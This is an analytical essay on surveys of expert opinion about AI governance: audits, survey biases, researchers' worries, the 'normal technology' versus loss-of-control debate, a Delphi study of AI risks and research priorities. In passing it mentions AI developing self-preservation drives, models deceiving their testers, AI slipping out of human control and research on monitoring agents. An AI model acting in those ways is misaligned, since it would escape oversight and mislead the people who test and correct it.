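| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 51 | 47 | 51% | 96% |
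| Notify the state before release | 51 | 37 | 40% | 85% |
| Have a plan for security incidents (optional) | 39 | 38 | 41% | 99% |
| Notify other companies before release (optional) | 38 | 16 | 17% | 76% |

For 16 of the 50 practices, a majority of invitees agreed, even if everyone who didn't answer is counted as disagreeing. All 16 were in compulsory questions. A plan for security incidents was nearly as popular as audits among those who rated it, but 53 answers are missing, so we can't be sure that a majority of invitees support it.

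The lower bounds are also very pessimistic, since they assume that none of the 41 would have supported an audit. Support would have reached 75 percent of all invitees, the usual threshold in Delphi studies, if 19 of the 41 had agreed, which seems likely given how the other 51 answered.

Few other surveys can pass this test. Only a quarter of the people Uuk and colleagues invited took part, so even a unanimous result would not prove that most of those invited agreed.

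### The pull toward "agree"

More than a hundred studies have found that some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, a habit called acquiescence bias. Researchers tested 53 questions about rumors, conspiracy theories and political facts in the United States and China, giving some people a statement and others its opposite. On all but one question, more people endorsed the claim when that meant agreeing with it than when it meant rejecting its opposite. For one claim about the FBI director, the shares were 64 percent and 22 percent.

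Experts rating practices in their own field should be less prone to acquiescence bias than members of the public faced with an unfamiliar rumor, since people may agree when they don't know how to answer. The bias also varies with the question. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes research in which people said how well a statement described them instead of whether they agreed with it. Average scores were measurably lower on half of the positively worded questions, and the answers varied more. But in an experiment with three question formats, Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, found that answer options written for the particular question produced more positive answers than an agree/disagree scale.

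The 2023 survey had no protection against the habit of agreeing out of politeness. All fifty statements recommended ways for companies to be safer or more open, so a person who agreed with everything for that reason would look like a committed supporter of strict governance. The researchers could have given half the respondents a reversed statement, such as "AGI labs may release powerful models without a third-party audit."

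### Abstract measures with no price

The statement on audits did not define a powerful model, name who would pay the auditor, or explain what a company must do if the auditor finds a problem. It also gave no start date, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have pictured a practice starting now and others one starting "as we approach AGI".

Agreement in the survey weakened when a statement became a little more definite. Respondents overwhelmingly agreed that companies should restrict the use of powerful models after release for safety reasons, but they were less keen on particular ways of limiting access.

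| Statement | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| Establish appropriate safety restrictions | 98% | 82% |
| Release models in stages | 92% | 49% |
| Do not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 84% | 57% |
| Consider release only through a controlled interface | 76% | 45% |

The last statement asked companies only to "strongly consider" the step, so it might have received even less support with firmer wording. Schuett and colleagues suspect that support fell because the right way to release a model depends on the circumstances. That's plausible, but it also means that support for the first statement depended largely on the word "appropriate".

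The statements also left out trade-offs, and even a detailed proposal is easy to support when it appears to have no drawbacks. One of The Unjournal's evaluators asked whether respondents would still back red teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product. Participants in the researchers' workshop raised other drawbacks that the statements didn't mention. They said that companies might give up profits for safety only if their competitors did too, and that a company's records of known risks could become evidence against it in a lawsuit.

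Researchers can also fail to specify whether respondents should trade one risk off against another. Respondents to the summit survey said whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each risk. The critic suspected that some had assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one risk means less for another, while others had favored more resources for every risk.

### Agreement on principles before 2020

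In the late 2010s, companies, governments and nonprofits issued dozens of documents on the ethics of AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them to see whether a global agreement was emerging. Private companies had issued 19 of the 84, and government agencies 18.

Five principles appeared in more than half of the 84 documents: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all of them. Although a varied group of issuers often named the same principles, their documents differed on how to interpret them, why they mattered, what and whom they applied to, and how to put them into practice.

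Transparency, the most popular principle, is a good example. Some documents called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for them to disclose their use of data, their systems' limitations, or the amount of money they had invested. Data protection offices and nonprofits were the main advocates of audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A company planning to publish a software tool and a regulator planning to send in inspectors could both claim to support transparency.

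Some of the documents' proposals also conflicted. Jobin and colleagues note that larger and more diverse datasets might make a system less biased, but that collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal information. The documents did not settle which principle should take priority in a conflict, or who should enforce any of them.

Part of the convergence came from how the documents were counted. "Transparency" covered eight terms, including explainability, communication and disclosure, so two documents could count toward the same total without sharing a single demand. The 2023 survey has less of this problem because everyone rated the same sentence. "Commission third-party audits" is also much more specific than "be transparent", which leaves less room for hidden disagreement. Still, the problem with the earlier count is a good reason to ask supporters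 of audits what they have in mind before concluding that they agree.

### The organizer's interests

An organization that runs a survey chooses the invitees, the statements and the headline, and it may prefer one result to another. The Centre for the Governance of AI wanted to help create best practices, and its public summary, by Schuett and colleagues, announced "overwhelming support" for many of them. Three of the six people who wrote the 2024 survey on systemic risks, including the lead author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Participants can have interests too. Jobin and colleagues mention a suspicion that companies promoted ethical guidelines partly to avoid regulation, and an employee of a frontier company might endorse voluntary practices for the same reason.

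These interests justify a closer look at the methods, but they don't show that the results are wrong. The Centre registered its analysis plan in advance and published the count for every answer to every statement, so an outsider can calculate the bounds above. It had the most freedom when choosing the statements, and a researcher who doubted the value of AI safety work might have written a very different set of fifty.

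### What The Unjournal's evaluators said

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two evaluations of the 2023 survey in May 2025. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) reports that both evaluators rated the paper highly and found it valuable for policy and for debate about AI safety. The second evaluation involved a minor conflict of interest. The first praised the paper for bringing evidence to the subject, but described its finding as broad support across companies, governments and civil society, although no respondent had reported working in government.

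*Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (Reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025) collects the main criticisms. Three of the six in the table below match limitations already conceded in the survey paper.

| The evaluators' criticism | What Schuett and colleagues had conceded |
|---|---|
| The sample may over-represent safety-minded people | They probably favored experts they knew, and those who replied may differ from those who didn't |
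| The statements capture agreement in principle | Abstract wording probably raised agreement |
| Agreement could mean many different things | They did not ask for reasons |
| The statements avoid trade-offs | Not among the limitations they list |
| Companies may simply be endorsing their own practices | They disclose where the statements came from, but do not list this as a limitation |
| The results do not show that companies need better risk management | Not among the limitations they list |

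Of the 51 respondents, 25 (49 percent) worked at the companies. The first evaluator understated this share, putting it at over 40 percent. The paper's figure of 43.9 percent is lower because it is a share of all the sectors respondents named, and they could name several.

The last row contains the only claim identified in the evaluation summary as possibly overstated. Schuett and colleagues wrote that their findings suggested companies needed to improve their risk management. The evaluator was willing to agree with that but couldn't see how it followed from the results. The evaluator is right about the survey, which asked what companies should do, not what they were doing. But Schuett and colleagues had also looked for public evidence that companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team, and found none. Their conclusion therefore depends on both the ratings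 and that search, and a lack of public evidence is weak evidence of what happens inside a company.

The evaluators wanted a follow-up to have explicit criteria for including statements and to include questions that make respondents face trade-offs. They also wanted the caveats about what agreement means to appear alongside the results. Reinstein added that a new survey should have a more carefully selected sample. The original authors had already asked for much of this, including a larger, more systematic sample and research into respondents' reasons. They also wanted surveys of the public, which the evaluators didn't mention in their published comments.

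### Which biases could reverse the result

Non-response can't overturn the majority for audits among the people invited, and acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, almost certainly can't either. Only 42 percent of those who rated the statement on notifying other companies agreed with it. Suppose they all agreed out of habit, and that the same share of all respondents had this habit. Out of every 100 respondents, 58 would then be judging the statements on their merits, and 56 of those 58, or 97 percent, must have supported audits to bring the total to 98. The calculation is rough, because different numbers of people rated the two statements and the pull toward agreement may be stronger when a statement sounds obviously good. But the bias would have to be far larger to turn support into opposition.

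The organizer's interests can distort the results only through the choices they influence. In a survey with published counts, those choices are mostly whom to invite and which statements to include.

The choice of whom to invite could produce a majority that does not exist in the wider profession. Suppose that the field has 500 specialists and that the 92 invitees supported audits at the same rate as those who replied, which would make 90 supporters. Support across the field would fall below half if more than 60 percent of the other 408 did not support them. That is possible, but there is little sign of it. Data protection offices were calling for audits of AI before 2020, for reasons that had little to do with AGI, and most of the specialists in the 2024 survey thought audits would be effective against discrimination as well as biological threats. A reversal is easier to imagine for pausing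 development when dangerous capabilities appear, because that policy makes most sense to people who expect such capabilities soon.

Fifty people agreed with an abstract statement about audits that mentioned no drawbacks, but the result could be the opposite for any particular audit rule. Someone can sincerely support audits and still vote against a rule under which an audit takes six months, gives a government inspector access to the model's parameters, and lets a competitor release first. The 2023 survey can't show how many of the 50 would do so, because it didn't include such a rule.

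## The case that experts are divided because they fear different things

Two experts might agree that companies should commission third-party audits but want the auditors to look for different things. An expert who thinks AI systems could slip out of human control wants auditors to check whether a model deceives the people testing it. An expert who worries about discrimination wants them to check how the model ranks job applicants. A survey would count both as supporters of the same measure.

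Some people argue that experts are normally divided over AI governance, because what they want governments and companies to do depends on what they think could go wrong, and their beliefs about that differ widely. On this view, better survey sampling and wording wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it is about what a policy is for. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think experts are unlikely to reach a consensus about AI risks, since their differences lie in worldviews that evidence may never settle. They also argue that a defense against one kind of risk can make another kind worse. If they are right, experts who disagree about what a policy is for will eventually disagree about its rules too.

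### What worries AI researchers most

The largest body of evidence comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study of 4,260 responses from AI researchers. The team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to the preprint server arXiv since 2020, and in June 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516. Their response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4,260 responses analyzed represent 4.3 percent of the people emailed.

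The respondents worked in 92 countries, and 77 percent were at universities or research organizations. They are AI researchers, not AI policy experts, and their worries may have changed since the summer of 2024, when AI was much less capable.

One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The table gives the eight most common worries and some others that matter for this debate.

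| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

No category reached 11 percent. This spread supports the idea that experts fear different things. It is weaker evidence that they are in conflict, because someone who wrote about jobs may be nearly as troubled by misinformation.

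O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize that only about 3 percent (some 126 people) named existential risk, and they present this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative, long-term dangers. Karanam, the main coder of the answers, is more careful, pointing out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group wrote about the control or "alignment" of future AI, meaning whether it will act as people intend. Together, existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI and human disempowerment account for between 4.0 and 10.4 percent of answers, depending on how many answers fell into more than one category. Even the higher figure is a small minority, but it would put these fears about level with malicious use, the most common answer.

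The team also compared the researchers with the British public, using a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The two groups differed more about AI's benefits than about its harms. Eighty-seven percent of researchers thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 percent of the public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1 percent of researchers, did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives. But when respondents picked harms from a list, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers were sampled worldwide, although those based in Britain answered much like the rest.

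If priorities follow from beliefs, beliefs about AI should predict worries, and to some extent they did. About half of the researchers (51 percent) thought AGI was inevitable, while 24 percent disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1 percent of those who disagreed. Hype was the top worry for 2 percent and 10 percent, respectively. Yet those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI development to go as fast as possible, so the link between what someone expects and what policy they want is looser than the argument assumes.

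These researchers seem to differ from the safety specialists who answered the 2023 survey on at least one measure. Most of the researchers wanted advanced AI models to be open source, whereas most of the specialists opposed open-sourcing powerful models unless the models were shown to be safe. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define "open source", and a person could agree with both statements. Still, a reader of the 2023 results would not expect open models to be so popular among AI researchers at large.

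### Why an open question gives a lower figure

Other surveys make existential risk look far more prominent. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, asked 2,778 AI researchers directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent.

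The same people could have produced both that figure and the 3 percent, because a question about someone's greatest worry leaves out their other worries. Suppose 100 researchers all believe that misinformation is certain to do damage and that AI has a 15 percent chance of ending humanity. In response to the open question, all 100 might name misinformation because it is already happening, and their answers would show no concern about extinction. If asked directly about extinction, they would all put the chance at 15 percent. Similarly, most people want a smoke alarm even though few would name a house fire as their greatest worry.

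Answers to an open question also depend on what comes to mind, while a direct question supplies the idea. A direct question can inflate the result, since someone who has never thought about extinction has to write down a number and may hesitate to write zero. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for these probabilities, because there is no set of similar past events to count. Those are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but the 3 percent still doesn't measure how many researchers take the risk seriously.

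### Tools and agents

Field asked a smaller group about the beliefs behind their disagreement. The survey went by email to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short text about AI, and rated the statements again.

The answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view thought future AI would have no goals of its own, that we could always switch it off, and that warnings of catastrophe were generally overblown. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

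Field clustered opinions rather than people, linking two opinions if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is modest. Field did not count how many respondents held each set of opinions, so the results show that certain opinions tend to go together, but not that AI experts fall into two camps.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
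| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
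| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people overstate those risks. Those figures total 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to monitor it. But anyone who saw only the 77 percent figure would miss how divided the respondents were. The first statement also doesn't specify which catastrophes should concern researchers or what they should do about them.

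The safety researchers stand out in the table, but there were very few of them. Field's percentages for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, which would mean eight safety researchers. Most of them had also taken part in the fellowship program that funded the survey.

Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21 percent of respondents had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 percent thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

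However, causation could run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The texts Field gave respondents barely changed their opinions, and the shifts were too small to rule out chance. That counts against the idea that skeptics only need better information, but the test was weak because respondents read for only a few minutes.

### Resilience and loss of control

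In policy debates, the division is clearest between two outlooks, each set out in a widely read text from April 2025.

*AI as Normal Technology* presents the resilience outlook. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, a powerful technology that spread slowly because people had to reorganize their work around it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their thesis that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, so society has many chances to intervene. They worry mainly about what people will do with AI, such as carrying out cyberattacks, undermining democracy or increasing inequality. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero.

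Their main remedy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm wherever it comes from. For instance, they would guard against biological attacks by improving the screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and still want resilience at the center of policy.

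*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and their co-authors, is the best-known statement of the loss-of-control outlook. It describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and speeds it up until it produces superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that this loop will begin within two to ten years and calls the disagreement "paradigmatic". If this view is right, better defenses at hospitals and power companies will not be enough, because the danger starts inside an AI company, and governance has to cover the development of AI as well as its use.

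Experts disagree mainly about whether obstacles outside the laboratory would hold back an AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think they would, because new designs don't remove the need for real-world data or make institutions adapt faster. In late 2025 they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can.

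### What both sides accept

In July 2025, the think tank CSET hosted a two-day workshop where people from both sides tried to find strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they failed. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who was there, then brought the authors together and drafted a joint text, which the others rewrote until it represented their views. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), they accept the following governance measures:

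- Frontier AI developers must disclose their safety measures, and should explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors regularly examine models during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers get stronger protection, and outside researchers get "safe harbors" that let them study safety without fear of legal trouble.
- Governments build up the technical expertise to track AI, and can help to evaluate models that matter for national security.
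- Nobody gives today's AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
- Information about capabilities, safety incidents and test results flows quickly to the public, so that no company can make rapid gains in secret.

Third-party audits and incident reporting, which did well in the 2023 and 2024 surveys, appear again here. Their reappearance is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a sampling frame full of people with similar fears. It also bears out the hope Narayanan and Kapoor expressed earlier that year in *AI as Normal Technology* that people with very different beliefs could agree on policies that would help whatever happens with AI. Their list included transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and legal protection for researchers.

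The two sides want some of these measures for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor want more disclosure from companies, partly because policymakers know so little about how people use and misuse AI. Kokotajlo wants outsiders to be able to "check the AI company's homework" on the way to superintelligence, as he told Axios in *First look* (2026). His group also expects openness to make an international agreement easier to enforce, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A single disclosure rule could serve all these purposes.

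A single advocate can also have two separate reasons for supporting a measure. The think tank IFP wants governments to prepare for the possibility that AI will automate AI research, citing both the direct risks and the danger that a political backlash will produce badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centers. Someone who dismisses the direct risks could still accept the argument about backlash.

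The few people who wrote *Common Ground* were willing to look for agreement, so it can't show how many others in either camp would accept the list. Like the 2023 survey, it doesn't address the trade-offs of the measures. But its writers discussed the points with their opponents and recorded where their reasons differed.

### Where the agreement breaks

Most of the shared measures produce information, but experts disagree about how to act on it. Suppose an audit finds that a new model is very good at breaking into hospital networks. One response is to use the time before release to warn hospitals and fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to do this. Another response is to stop the release. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier,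 Part 2"*, wants the government to be able to block a company from releasing a dangerous model, training it or using it internally.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue against broad powers of this kind, which restrict companies because of harms that have not happened yet and that other people would cause. The powers may also achieve little, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Lifland admits that giving the government this power has "many huge problems", but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. The argument about open-weight models is also much weaker against his main fear, which is an AI improving itself inside a company. That danger begins before any public release, and a few months could matter a great deal.

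| Measure | Resilience outlook | Loss-of-control outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection | Support | Support |
| Keeping today's AI out of control of critical systems | Support | Support, but might hand over more once AI is demonstrably safe |
| Alignment research | Support, as one defense among several | Support, as essential for the most advanced AI |
| Open-weight models | Promote, with caution | Would have companies share everything except the weights |
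| Government power to block a model | Oppose licensing and broad restrictions on release | Support |

Releasing model weights openly is the clearest case of a measure that could help against one danger and worsen another. It spreads power among more people, which Narayanan and Kapoor want, but nobody can withdraw a released model that turns out to be dangerous. The conflict over concentrated power has narrowed, though. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that defending against superintelligence would require putting control in few hands. The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan instead calls for several companies in several countries to reach similar capabilities, under an agreement to slow down.

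The federal government has not adopted even the measures that experts agree on. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in 2026 that it had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or safe harbors, and they blame its struggle to make policy through its normal processes. If they are right, more consensus among experts would not help much.

The two outlooks also leave some experts out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe another group, who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want to limit how far AI disrupts them. They might welcome independent audits but object to another point in *Common Ground*, that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. In the University College London survey, researchers who named jobs as their greatest worry outnumbered those who named existential risk by two to one.

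## What experts put first when they must choose

People who fear different things can approve the same list of measures as long as nobody asks which should come first. The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues did not make respondents choose among its fifty practices, and on average 85 percent agreed with each one. Governments often have to choose, because a legislature may have time for only one AI bill a year and few people are qualified to audit a frontier model.

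### Rating and ranking

Rating each item alone and ranking the items against one another can give very different impressions of the same opinions.

Suppose three experts all strongly agree with third-party audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A survey that asks about each measure separately will find 100 percent agreement on all three, but it won't show a minister how the experts would rank them.

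| Expert | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Audits | Incident reporting | Whistleblower protection |
| B | Incident reporting | Whistleblower protection | Audits |
| C | Whistleblower protection | Audits | Incident reporting |

Each measure has one first place, one second and one third, so adding up the places produces a tie. Comparing the measures in pairs doesn't produce a winner either, because two of the three experts prefer audits to incident reporting, two prefer incident reporting to whistleblower protection, and two prefer whistleblower protection to audits. Voting theorists call this cycle Condorcet's paradox. If the minister can afford only one measure, any choice will leave two of the three experts preferring the same alternative.

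Real experts rarely divide this neatly, but researchers can't rule out such a split from separate ratings. To learn whether experts agree on an order of priority, researchers have to make them choose, for instance by asking them to rank the items, pick a few, or divide a fixed budget among them.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The largest recent attempt to set priorities is a three-round Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. Most of the core team work at the MIT FutureTech research group or the University of Queensland. The study's 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79 percent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of colleagues, and 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Other panelists nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional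 networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried about them than their colleagues are.

In late 2025, the experts judged how much harm each risk could do over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Someone who expected substantial harm but feared worse might put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic".

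"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a global scale, such as the collapse of democracy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. A wave of fraud that cost the world $100 billion would still count as a catastrophe, as would a pandemic that killed more than a million people, so the probabilities below are not estimates of mass death alone.

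The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately didn't specify the efforts, and they concede that experts may have imagined different policies.

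The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
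| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" is broader and includes abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accidents or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so these five form a leading group, but their order within it means little. The ranking also depends on the measure. AI misalignment is not among the five most severe risks, but the experts gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which is higher than the chance they gave false information. They presumably expected false information to do a lot of damage, but usually not enough to be a catastrophe.

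Experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, and gave five of them more than 10 percent. Three of the five are in the table: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization. The other two are environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). Some experts commented on why these risks would persist, and one noted that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which gives them still more power. The figure for environmental harm is the least reliable, because only 34 experts said they knew the subject, fewer than for any other risk.

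The drop between the two scenarios is the closest the study comes to a judgment about policy. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, while the chances for dangerous capabilities, weapons and power centralization each fell by around 40 percent. The researchers warn that a risk with a higher starting figure has more room to fall. That can explain a larger drop in percentage points but not a larger proportional drop, so the experts seem to have considered competitive dynamics the most reducible of these four risks. Nobody knows which policies they had in mind, though. One expert may have pictured a treaty between the United States and China, and another a liability law.

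### How much weight the probabilities can bear

The percentages are averages of the experts' beliefs, and there is no track record to check them against. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Much of the gap between the experts' and forecasters' estimates comes from how catastrophe is defined, since one tournament counted only events that killed hundreds of millions of people.

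The probabilities also can't be added together, because a single cyberattack by an AI system could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics at once. The researchers didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

Different people also rated different risks. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 to 163, depending on the risk, and specialists may be unusually alarmed about their own subject. Comparing the ratings for environmental harm and dangerous capabilities therefore partly means comparing two groups of experts.

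### The top three concerns

One question avoids that problem because the researchers showed all 24 risks to the whole panel and asked each expert to pick up to three that most concerned them. They didn't ask for a full ranking because ranking 24 items is tiring and people put little thought into the bottom of a long list.

| Risk | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
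| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Nearly three quarters of the experts left out even the most popular choice. The researchers themselves describe the result as "dispersion rather than consensus".

The list also differs from the severity ratings. Competitive dynamics tied for first on severity but isn't among the top five concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth among the concerns and twentieth on severity. Experts outside a field may give more weight to dangers that are easy to picture, or they may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

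This is a reason to doubt claims that experts agree on which AI risk matters most. It is weaker evidence against a shared set of governance measures, because a good audit could check for several of these dangers.

### Who should act

The experts agreed more about who should deal with the risks. They rated seven groups from "not at all responsible" to "primarily responsible". For nearly all the risks, the typical rating for developers of general-purpose AI was in the top two categories, and ratings for governments, regulators and standards bodies were about as high. The experts typically rated members of the public affected by AI as minimally or moderately responsible, although they considered this group and AI users the most vulnerable.

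Not all the experts accepted this division. One compared AI to a knife and argued that a person who uses a general-purpose tool to do harm is more responsible than its maker. The experts also disagreed about companies that supply computing power and data. One saw no way to hold these suppliers responsible for the risk of discrimination without giving up privacy, while another pointed out that many developers switch on a supplier's bias-detection tool and trust it.

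Saeri and colleagues found that agreement was strongest at the extremes. When the median rating for a group's vulnerability was 5, the experts met the study's test for consensus 81 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent when it was 3. Part of that gap comes from the test itself, which requires more than 60 percent of experts to choose exactly the median rating (one of the study's supplements gives the threshold as 50 percent). About half of the experts must have chosen 5 for the median to be 5, while the median can be 3 even if hardly anyone chose 3.

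"Responsibility" also combined a duty to act, the ability to act, and a part in causing the harm. A government, for example, might be able to prevent a harm it did nothing to cause. Because the experts rated each group separately, they could call both companies and governments primarily responsible. Their answers don't settle whether governments should pass laws now or give companies time to act voluntarily.

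### What the three rounds changed

Between rounds, the experts saw the group's ratings, one another's comments, and summaries of those comments, some written by AI. The paper gives no figures for how far the answers moved or converged, so readers can't tell how much the exchange of reasons mattered. Someone else could work it out from the public data.

Two features of the study would complicate that calculation. The researchers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, so it was easiest to leave them unchanged. Also, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. If the final ratings were closer together than the first, people may have changed their minds, or those with unusual opinions may have dropped out.

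Many of the experts who supplied the answers are also among the paper's 188 authors, so the author list does not represent 188 independent endorsements of the findings. Only the five members of the core team designed the study or analyzed the data. The rest helped with the investigation and reviewed the text. Authorship is a sensible reward for a long, unpaid task, and the researchers collected the answers anonymously.

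### Scores for research areas

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was designed to help funders decide which technical research to support. It divided research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas. The team invited 515 researchers, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Of the 43 who described their background, 84 percent specialized in machine learning or computer science and only 7 percent in public policy.

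The respondents chose the fields they knew and rated two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The other was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers called these "importance" and "tractability" and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score.

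Take research on monitoring AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nine people rated it, giving an average of 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability:

promise = 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7, out of a possible 25

That put it fourth. Research on predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow came first, with a score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Only three people rated its importance, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, its score would have been 19.8 and it would have come third. The rest of the top five were tests of whether models can help with weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, or carry out cyberattacks.

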